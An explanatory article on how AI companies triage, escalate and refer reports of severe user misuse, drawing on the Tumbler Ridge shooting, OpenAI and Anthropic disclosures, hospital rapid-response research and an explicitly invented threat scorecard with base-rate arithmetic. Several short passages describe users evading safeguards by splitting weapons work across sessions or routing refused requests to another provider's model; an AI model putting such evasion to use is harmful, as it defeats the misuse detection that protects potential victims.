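# Escalation and on-call protocols for severe AI misuse

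## What happens to a report of severe misuse

An escalation and on-call protocol for severe AI misuse is the written procedure that staff at an AI company follow when they learn that a user may be about to cause serious harm. It covers who reads the warning and how soon, who may close an account or call the police, and who does this work at night and at weekends. Some warnings are flags, which are automated signals that a conversation or account may break the rules or show danger, and others are messages from users, employees or outsiders. A warning that a user may cause death, serious injury or comparable harm is a critical misuse report. Much of what the public knows about how a company handles such a report comes from a single case, the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

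### Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 to February 2026

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral, which means telling the police or another authority about a user without being asked. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account that month, but it decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral and did not notify the police.

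Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Once the shooter's name was public, staff found her second account and gave that to the police as well. Federal ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in 2025, but that it had since loosened its criteria and would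 refer the same account today. She also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and committed the company to periodically checking the thresholds at which its software raises a flag. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI and the victims' families agree on little beyond this sequence, and they are disputing in court who decided against a referral and on whose advice. An American journalist has published some of the conversations, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its practices and its exchanges with the shooter, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler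 Ridge shooting* (2026).

The agreed facts alone show that the problem arose after detection. The account was flagged in June 2025, eight months before the attack. People reviewed it and considered a referral, but the case went no further than the company.

### The stages of review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, gives the clearest public description of what happens between a flag and a call to the police. A case can pass through five stages.

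Software detects misuse by scanning what users write and how they behave. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

Trained staff then review the flagged account or conversation, including the surrounding exchanges and any pattern over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. This review is called triage, which means sorting cases by urgency. A reviewer may dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. A trigger is a written condition that requires the reviewer to escalate.

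OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Enforcement usually means a ban. Staff may also close the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones, and users can appeal. A ban or temporary pause can also serve as containment, limiting harm before staff finish assessing the case. For example, in a California lawsuit a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a human team reviewed it the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

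OpenAI refers a case to the police only as the last step, and only when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. In most cases, it bans the user and tells nobody else.

Banning a user and referring them to the police are separate decisions, rather than lower and higher levels of the same response. A ban depends on whether the user broke a rule, while a referral depends on whether somebody is in danger, so a company can make the right decision about a ban and still misjudge the danger.

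OpenAI's own description gives no time limit for any stage, no count of the cases that reach each one, and no job title for the person who makes the final decision. An earlier OpenAI announcement, quoted by Futurism, mentioned only "specialized pipelines" leading to a small trained team with authority to ban accounts. The April text adds a separate investigation stage, though OpenAI may have been running it before describing it.

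Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes enforcement figures but no comparable description of the stages. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it counted 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, about 3 per cent. The totals cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it, so the number of bans for critical misuse cannot be worked out from them. Anthropic bans accounts in large numbers, and some of those bans are mistakes. The same page does not give the number of cases that Anthropic took to the police on its own initiative.

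Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic says its employees have an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving harmful use. The company also has internal procedures for handling warnings from users or third parties about suicide and self-harm, and staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is.

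The rest of what is known comes from police work. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the statements, they went to a human review team because of their severity, and that team reported them. By 30 September she faced a felony charge.

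The time of the report to the police is also public for an earlier case. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), drawing on the San Francisco Standard, describes a user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this the safeguards process "working as intended", and the man said he had been joking. It is unknown whether the flag sat unread over the weekend or reviewers spent those days on it, which matters a great deal for judging the on-call arrangements. Brinsa complains that Anthropic publishes what it may do but not who does it, how fast, or against what threshold, and this is a fair complaint on the published record.

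### Kinds of critical report

A single queue for all critical reports would mix cases that differ in how long staff have to act and in who can prevent the harm. The times below are rough and come partly from a few disclosed cases.

| Kind of report | Time available | Who can stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to other people | Hours to months | Police; sometimes the intended victim |
| Suicide or self-harm | Possibly minutes | The user, people close to the user, helplines, emergency services |
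| Child sexual abuse | Often past for existing images; short where a child is in danger now | Police and child-protection agencies |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Usually weeks or more | The AI company, by refusing help; governments; other AI companies |
| Serious cyberattack | Hours | The AI company, by cutting access; the organisation under attack |

Threats to others vary most in how quickly they escalate. Eight months passed between the flag and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, while the woman in Florida went from making a threat to saying she had a gun within a day. An AI company can't take away a weapon by acting on an account, so prevention depends on someone who can reach the person. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described a detailed plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and the report led to his arrest, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects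 and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

With self-harm, the user and the potential victim are the same person, so some of the usual responses can make things worse. Closing the account may end the only conversation in which the user is talking about it. When Anthropic first let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end abusive chats, it excluded cases where someone might be at imminent risk, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. Anthropic says a detection system separate from the model shows Claude users who seem to be in distress a banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool. OpenAI's reviewers can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in April the company said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI describes police referral as a response to harm to others.

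Child sexual abuse leaves the least room for discretion. Anthropic's usage policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, commits the company to reporting such material, and any attempt to coerce or entice a minor, to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them, and 12,614 of those came from hash-matching. Investigators already knew of the matched files, so staff can handle most of the reports quickly as routine paperwork. The reports that someone should be woken up for are the 193, just over 1%, that covered grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor.

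Reports about biological weapons tend to develop slowly and be hard to interpret. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The same knowledge could help warn of a pandemic or build a weapon, and Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists it described meant harm. It presented the cases as evidence of worrying research, not of an imminent attack. The person on call therefore has less to decide in such a case than a specialist has over the following days. The AI company can withhold part of what the user needs, and Anthropic's classifiers had automatically blocked the most dangerous requests. Bans were less effective, as one operator returned within days of losing its accounts and had built its service to use a competitor's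 model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Cyberattacks happen much faster. Anthropic described one intruder who went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another breach that took only hours from first access to bulk data theft. Anthropic chose these cases as notable, so they show the fast end rather than the average. Claude was carrying out much of the work in such attacks, so cutting off access can stop part of the harm at once, but only the victim can revoke credentials the attacker already holds. The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. One group used an AI access key stolen from a company for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A reviewer who shuts off such a key also cuts off the company that owns it, so someone needs to phone that company, which is a victim too.

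### Why hospitals, and where the comparison fails

Direct evidence on how well AI companies handle these cases is scarce. Hospitals have studied a similar problem for decades, in which busy ward staff have to notice the few patients who suddenly deteriorate. Many hospitals have a rapid-response team that comes to a deteriorating ward patient when set criteria are met. Doctors are on call, which means they are assigned to respond within a set time, including at night and at weekends, when an urgent alert, or page, summons them. Shifts end while patients are still ill, so each change of staff requires a handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility from one person or team to the next. Monitors that sound too often produce alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many false alarms.

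An AI company's safety staff face most of the same conditions as hospital staff, including rare emergencies among many harmless flags, night cover, cases that outlast a shift, and decisions based on partial information. They also face imminent harm in the clinical sense, which is serious harm expected so soon that delay could remove the chance to prevent it. Hospital research on fatigue, missed pages and information lost between shifts probably applies to them, because the staff are fairly similar. Research on which warning signs identify the right patients is less likely to apply, because vital signs have little in common with text.

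A nurse who is worried about a patient can take a blood pressure and ask questions. Guidance for primary care clinics from the AIMS Center at the University of Washington calls for a risk assessment of every patient whom staff identify as suicidal, and for a safety plan that clinician and patient write together. The Cleveland Clinic also expects its staff to go beyond screening and work with the patient. A reviewer at an AI company has only a log to go on, and in the San Francisco and Florida cases the users explained themselves only after the police were involved. The man in San Francisco said he was joking, and the woman in Florida said she used AI as a "diary".

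The criteria for calling a rapid-response team rest largely on measurements that patients cannot easily fake, though patients do hide some things, such as suicidal thoughts. Users of an AI system can write whatever they like. Anthropic found weapons developers splitting their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose, and it considers open malice often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. If that is right, the reports that look most alarming will over-represent unsophisticated actors.

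A false alarm can also do more harm here than in a hospital. An unnecessary visit from a rapid-response team disturbs the patient somewhat, but an unnecessary referral to law enforcement can bring armed officers to someone's door and leave that person with a criminal charge. Adopting a hospital's willingness to call early therefore needs its own justification.

Hospital staff also find out whether they judged a patient's urgency correctly. If they rate a patient as less urgent than the case proves to be (under-triage), the patient usually gets worse in front of them, and they soon notice the opposite error (over-triage) too. An AI company that bans a user generally loses sight of that user. If it calls the police and nothing happens, nobody can tell a prevented attack from an empty threat. Anthropic learned of one group's apparently failed guided-rocket test because the builders returned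 to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong, but few cases provide such feedback. OpenAI learned from the news what its June 2025 decision had missed. Without outcomes, a company cannot calculate its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of truly dangerous cases that they catch, or the positive predictive value of its flags, the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous.

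## Writing the criteria that call a person in

An AI company seldom learns how its cases end, so it cannot work out from its own records which warning signs deserve an urgent page. Hospitals can, and they write their rules in two ways. With single triggers, ward staff must call the rapid-response team if a patient has one abnormal sign. With a summed score, staff add up points for several signs, and the total determines who comes. Either kind of rule can also let staff call simply because they are worried.

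### Single triggers and summed scores

Hospitals in MERIT, a large Australian trial of rapid-response teams, used single triggers, so ward staff had to call the team for any one of these signs: a threatened airway, a cardiac or respiratory arrest, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 a minute, a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90, a drop of more than two points on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a standard measure of consciousness), or repeated or prolonged seizures. The list was short enough to fit on a card behind each ID badge. It can miss a patient when several signs worsen slightly at once but none crosses its threshold.

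Summed scores are meant to catch that patient. The best known is the UK's National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2, which NHS England has required for adults in acute hospitals since 2019. Staff give 0 to 3 points for each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. They add 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. The table compares some of these points, as listed in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, with the MERIT triggers.

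| Sign | MERIT trigger | NEWS2: 1 point | NEWS2: 2 points | NEWS2: 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | Below 5 or above 36 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 90 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or lower, 220 or higher |
| Oxygen saturation | None | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or lower |

A hypothetical patient breathes 22 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 93% and a systolic blood pressure of 105. These signs meet no MERIT trigger, but they score 2, 2 and 1 on NEWS2, for a total of 5. Under the guidance, a total of 5 calls for urgent review by clinicians trained in acute illness, and a total of 7 calls for assessment by a team with critical-care skills. Below 5, ward staff mostly just measure the signs more often. According to *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, many hospitals also call for review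 when any one sign scores 3, so they combine a total score with single-sign triggers.

Adding the rule about any single 3 produces many more alerts and catches few extra events. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined just over 100,000 admissions to a Birmingham hospital over nine months, checking whether each patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours of their first score of the day. This happened 580 times. A total of 5 or more identified 268 of those events (46%) and produced 13,793 alerts. Adding the single-3 rule identified 20 more events and produced 8,040 more alerts, or about 400 for each extra event, compared with 52 per event for the total alone.

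These figures come from one hospital, where staff were acting on alerts from an older score, which may have prevented some of the events. A vital sign also earns 3 points on NEWS2 well before it would meet a MERIT trigger. For breathing rate, NEWS2 gives 3 points at 25 breaths a minute, while MERIT required more than 36. The Birmingham data are therefore evidence against single triggers with loose limits, but they don't show how a few extreme triggers would perform. The more sobering result is that the summed score missed more than half the events despite its detail.

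Pankhurst and colleagues also found that NEWS2 separated patients better with every reading than with only the first of each day. Staff measure worrying patients more often, so the score seems to work better for following people already known to be ill than for screening a whole hospital. An AI company should probably apply a scorecard to accounts its software has already flagged, and not expect much from running one across all its users.

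### When staff are worried

The last criterion on MERIT's list let staff call if a patient met none of the others but they were seriously worried. *Triggers for emergency team activation* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2010) compared the reasons for calls in the trial. Worry was the reason for 14.1% of calls in the hospitals that introduced an emergency team and 0.4% in those that did not, where staff mostly called the existing cardiac arrest team. In the hospitals without a new team, 20.8% of calls came when the patient already had three or more abnormal signs, compared with 10.2% in the others. This fits the idea that staff call earlier when they may call on worry alone, but staff in the hospitals with new teams had also spent months learning about early calls in general.

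It is harder to say whether acting on staff worry saves lives. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, start from the observation that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition before routine measurements reveal it. Beitler, Link and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, followed one American teaching hospital that promoted clinical judgement as a key trigger alongside vital signs, and mortality fell. They could compare the hospital only with its own earlier years, and it introduced the team and the judgement rule together, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed.

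The evidence for the concern criterion applies only weakly to a reviewer at an AI company, who works only from a log, but the reasoning behind it still applies well. People can threaten violence in ways that no list anticipates, and an experienced reviewer may notice that something is off before being able to name the rule it meets. A mistaken call also does little harm at this stage, since the reviewer is only asking a colleague to look. Nurses in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* were unsure whether others would think their reasons for calling appropriate, so the written rule should explicitly make worry a sufficient reason to call.

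### The MERIT trial and the argument over it

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested whether criteria plus a team prevent harm. The study randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team (the local name for a rapid-response team) and 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurement, the 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when and how to call. The teams then ran for six months. The main outcome was the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

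| Per 1,000 admissions | Without a team | With a team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Combined outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the team had no effect. With a team, calls nearly tripled and every harm was slightly rarer, but chance could easily explain the differences in harm.

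Critics say the trial was too small to settle the matter. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, point out that the investigators expected to need 18 hospitals to detect a 30% reduction. But events were rarer and hospitals more varied than expected, and the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The combined outcome was about 9% lower with a team, a difference that a trial of 23 hospitals was unlikely to confirm or rule out.

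Another complaint is that the hospitals barely used the new system. Among patients who met the criteria and went on to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports on a single hospital that prepared for a year. It had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, compared with 8.7 in MERIT, and long-term mortality fell. The comparison hospitals may also have changed, since their arrest teams sometimes behaved like rapid-response teams, and arrests and unexpected deaths fell in both groups during the trial. It is also possible that the teams did not work, which is the first explanation that *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* attributes to the MERIT investigators.

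In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, some of the investigators (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the data and found that each 10% rise in the proportion of calls that came early was associated with 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. They found no such link for the combined outcome. Because they defined an early call as one not associated with an arrest or a death, a hospital with more arrests will have more calls about arrests, and so a smaller share of early ones, whatever its team achieves. This makes the analysis a weak reason to overturn the main result.

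For an AI company, the 30% figure matters most. The hospitals had written criteria, posters and trained staff, yet staff made no call for most of the patients who should have prompted one. An AI company has an advantage over a ward because software can apply some criteria and page someone without waiting for a person to decide. That advantage doesn't extend to criteria that require a person to read a conversation and judge what it means.

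### What later reviews found

Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable than MERIT at first sight. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, combined 29 studies and found that adult hospital deaths were 13% lower with a rapid-response system and cardiac arrests 35% lower. Most of those studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the system. In the few adult studies with stronger designs, the reductions were only 9% and 26%. They also found no relationship between how often staff called the team and how many patients died.

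Comparing a hospital with its own past can mislead because care tends to improve anyway, as it did in MERIT's comparison hospitals. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), a draft review for an international resuscitation body, describes a randomised trial in which the share of patients who received resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after the system was introduced. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the trend over time and the grouping of patients. In that review, 39 of 56 observational studies found significantly fewer arrests, but none of the three randomised trials, which included MERIT, did.

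Recorded arrests can also fall because more patients have do-not-resuscitate orders. In the studies that Maharaj and colleagues pooled, about one in ten patients whom the team saw received a new order. If such a patient later dies, staff do not attempt resuscitation, and some studies will record no arrest. The order may be good care, but it can lower the arrest count without preventing a death.

Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, a 2021 review that relied on four randomised trials with 455,226 patients, concluded that warning scores and specialist teams may make little or no difference to deaths, cardiac arrests or intensive-care admissions, and rated most of this evidence as low certainty. *Failure To Rescue*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers newer research and found a possibly large benefit, also based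 on low-strength evidence. A fair reading is that these systems probably prevent some cardiac arrests, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prevent deaths.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* still strongly recommend a team with explicit activation criteria. The clinical trials give an AI company reason to expect more calls from written criteria, but not to promise that those calls will save lives. The company has other good reasons to write its criteria down, such as being able to check afterwards whether a case met them.

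### Ten AI incidents against eight criteria

Nobody has run anything like MERIT at an AI company. The nearest thing is a paper exercise, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which took ten incidents through a flowchart of eight questions. The purpose was to help governments decide which incidents need an international response. "Escalate" in their paper means that countries should coordinate, a far higher bar than passing a case to a senior colleague. The questions run roughly as follows:

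1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as some do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leak out, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means escalating at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
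5. Is there harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Five incidents were rated "escalate": a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude, the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two were rated "alert", which means sharing information or offering support. The remaining three were discarded: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the military use of AI to choose targets, and a "failed escalation of credible risk signal". The last is recognisably the Tumbler Ridge case.

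Gomez and colleagues excluded Tumbler Ridge at their first question because they judged that the AI system was a possible way of detecting the attack and did not help cause it. This is consistent with their framework's purpose, which is to identify harm caused by AI. It would be a dangerous rule for an AI company's own staff, who may hold the only early evidence of a crime unrelated to anything the model wrote. The company's criteria need to be based on whether someone may be in danger, and staff can assess what the model contributed later.

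The ricin case shows that the questions are in the wrong order. Question 3 covers weapons assistance, which should trigger an immediate response, but the case failed question 1 because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the alleged plot. A reviewer working down a checklist at night will stop at the first "no". Questions about danger therefore have to come first, and questions that take an investigation to answer should come after someone has been called.

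Gomez and colleagues are more useful on triggers that need no confirmed harm. Most reporting laws apply only after damage occurs. Under California's SB 53, for example, unauthorised release of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can see the release but usually cannot see the injury. Gomez and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They favour acting before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one party can see both the risk and the result.

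A threat of violence often satisfies the first and last of these conditions, since the company sees the words and a relative may see the gun. The likelihood condition is harder to meet, because for most threats nobody can show that harm is probable. A trigger that only wakes an investigator can omit that condition, because a mistake loses someone an hour's sleep, but calling the police needs a stronger case.

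Question 4, on grouping, deals with events that look minor one at a time. Users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok at the peak, and a reviewer looking at any one of them might have rated it as moderate harm. The idea comes from a European regulation on digital resilience in finance, which requires firms to add together related computer failures with the same cause. The results also show a gap in the severity scale. The paper reports that the images and the psychological harm escalated on severity once grouped, but that neither reached the "severe" level, as worded, in any single category of harm. Each was one level below in several categories, and the scale had no way to add across categories, so the escalation seems to have rested on the assessors' own judgement.

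For continuous harm, such as distress among chatbot users, the paper suggests triggering on an abnormal change in the rate. The same idea would work for a company's on-call desk. If flags about violence in one town jump sharply in a day, someone should look, even if no single flag meets the criteria. The exercise covers only ten incidents, selected and judged by the people who ran it, so it is more useful for finding design mistakes than for measuring how often a framework works.

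### An invented scorecard for threats of violence

The card below combines these ideas for one kind of critical misuse report, a possible threat to other people. All its points, limits and cases are invented, and a company would have to adjust them to its number of reviewers. The card is for deciding how soon a trained investigator reads the case, not whether to call the police.

Three automatic triggers page the on-call investigator immediately, whatever the score:

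- The user says that an attack is under way or that they are on their way to one.
- The user threatens an identifiable person and claims to have a weapon.
- Threats appear on an account linked to someone whom the company has already banned for violence.

The San Francisco threat against Anthropic's chief executive would have met the second one on the Friday afternoon.

Every other flagged case gets a score.

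| Item | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Ambiguous talk of harming others | Repeated wish to harm others | Says they will do it |
| Target | A kind of person or place | A particular place or organisation | An identifiable person |
| Planning | Interest in how past attackers prepared | Questions about carrying out an attack | Practical steps, such as visiting the site |
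| Means | General interest in weapons | Trying to get a weapon | Says they have one |
| Pace | Talk of acting "one day" | Violent messages growing more frequent | A deadline, or goodbyes |
| Motive | A grievance | Fixation on it, or admiration for an attacker | Sees violence as the only way left |

A total of 0 to 5 leaves the case in the ordinary queue. From 6 to 11, an investigator reads the user's whole recent history the same day. At 12 or more, the investigator gets a page. Reviewers score the person rather than individual messages. They take the highest mark on each item across linked accounts over 90 days, so a plan spread over many chats still counts in full, and repeating one angry sentence adds no points. Any reviewer who is worried can move a case up one level without naming an item. The card leaves out the rule about any single 3 because of the problems it caused in Birmingham.

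On a Thursday night, a man writes that he has a gun and will shoot his former partner at her workplace on Saturday. This threat against a named target meets the second automatic trigger, so the page goes out before anyone scores the case.

Over five weeks, a dismissed warehouse worker has four flagged conversations. He never names a target or a date. In the first, he complains about managers and says that people like that deserve to suffer. In the second, he asks how the gunman in an old workplace shooting prepared, and says he understands him. Later he asks how to buy a rifle, and then he returns to the wish to make managers suffer, after a gap of two days instead of two weeks. A reviewer scoring each conversation alone would give none more than 4 points. Together they score 10: 2 for intent, 1 for target, 1 for planning, 2 for means, 2 for pace and 2 for motive. No automatic trigger applies,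 and nobody could call this "credible and imminent planning", the standard that OpenAI said the Tumbler Ridge account had failed to meet. Under the card, an investigator still gets the whole history that day.

A user is writing a thriller that includes a shooting at a factory. A reviewer sees fiction, with no intent and no weapon outside the plot, and gives 1 point at most. But the factory has the same unusual name as the employer in a job application the user drafted a month earlier. No item covers this, but the reviewer is uneasy and moves the case up a level. An investigator finds two years of drafts with the same setting and closes the case. The rule allowing this escalation worked as intended, even though the worry was a false alarm.

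I can construct a case that any card will catch, so these examples show only how the parts fit together.

### How the card compares with threat assessment

Research by psychologists and police on judging whether a person is moving towards violence supports the decision not to require a named target. For *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks by 41 attackers. Only about one in six attackers had threatened their targets directly, but in about four-fifths of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning something.

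Threat assessors call this "leakage", meaning that a person tells a third party about an intention to do harm. *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) lists it as one of eight warning behaviours. Others include research and preparation, fixation, identification with earlier attackers, a burst of activity, and a sense of last resort, all of which the card covers in some form. The card has no item for a first act of violence unrelated to the plan, which a reviewer would rarely see in a chat. It is unknown whether telling a chatbot predicts violence as well as telling a friend does, since people may tell a machine things they would never tell anyone who might react.

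The card departs from common practice by adding up points. With the HCR-20, a widely used guide to violence risk, assessors consider 20 factors and then make an overall judgement, and its developers advise against using a total to make clinical decisions. One factor can outweigh all the others, and very different people can have the same total. These problems would rule out using a total if the card determined how dangerous someone was. They matter less here because the total only sets the order in which investigators read cases, and the concern rule lets a person override a total that is too low.

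Assessors using such guides also draw on interviews, criminal records and people who know the subject, and they consider what holds someone back as well as what drives them. A log contains little of this. Even with fuller information, the tools are imprecise. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of risk tools covering nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. About 41% of those the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Serious violence is far rarer among chatbot users, so a much smaller share of the flags from a card like this one would be correct.

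## Setting the threshold: missed cases, false alarms and review capacity

Serious violence is so rare among chatbot users that most of the flags raised by even an excellent detector will be false alarms. How many are false depends on the threshold, the score above which the software flags a conversation. A low threshold overwhelms reviewers with harmless chats, but raising it means the software misses more dangerous people.

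### Why most flags are false

A hypothetical company handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 10 of them the user is dangerous. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.01%, so it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 1,000 a day. Of the day's roughly 1,009 flags, 9 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 0.9%.

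The general formula is

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous (here one in a million), *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate. This classifier is 9,000 times as likely to flag a dangerous conversation as a harmless one, which is very good. But harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, and 9,000 doesn't come close to making up for that. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to be more than 100 times lower.

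Having a person review the flags removes most of the false ones. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the dangerous conversations and correctly dismisses 95% of the harmless ones (a specificity of 95%). About 8 of the 9 true flags and 50 of the 1,000 false ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises to about 14%. The two stages together have now missed about 2 of the 10 dangerous users, and the reviewer missed nearly as many as the software.

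That 14% is probably too high, because the 1,000 false flags are the harmless conversations that look most like dangerous ones, such as those with thriller writers, true-crime fans and people making furious jokes about their boss. A reviewer who could dismiss 95% of ordinary chats will do worse on these. If specificity fell to 85%, 150 false flags would pass review, and only about 5% of the cases that passed would be dangerous.

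The number of dangerous users is also a guess, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. With 100 dangerous users a day instead of 10, about 8% of the classifier's flags would be correct. With 1 a day, fewer than 0.1% would be. No company can know this number directly, because it includes the users the company never flags.

At six minutes a flag, the first human review takes about 101 hours of work a day.

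### Moving the threshold

The table shows what happens when the invented company changes its threshold. It assumes that the classifier's scores for harmless and dangerous conversations follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that the second row matches the example above.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous ones caught, of 10 | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Hours of first review a day |
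|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.7 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 0.01% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.001% | 7.7 | 100 | 7% | 11 |
| 0.0001% | 6.0 | 10 | 37% | 2 |

Each step up the table catches fewer extra people for more work. The first step up from the bottom row takes about 5 hours of reading for each additional dangerous conversation found. The next takes about 69 hours, and the last about 1,250. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the last step costs about $62,000 per additional conversation. That would be cheap if each one saved a life, but finding a conversation doesn't save anyone by itself. The top row also sends 500 harmless users a day past the second reviewer, instead of 50.

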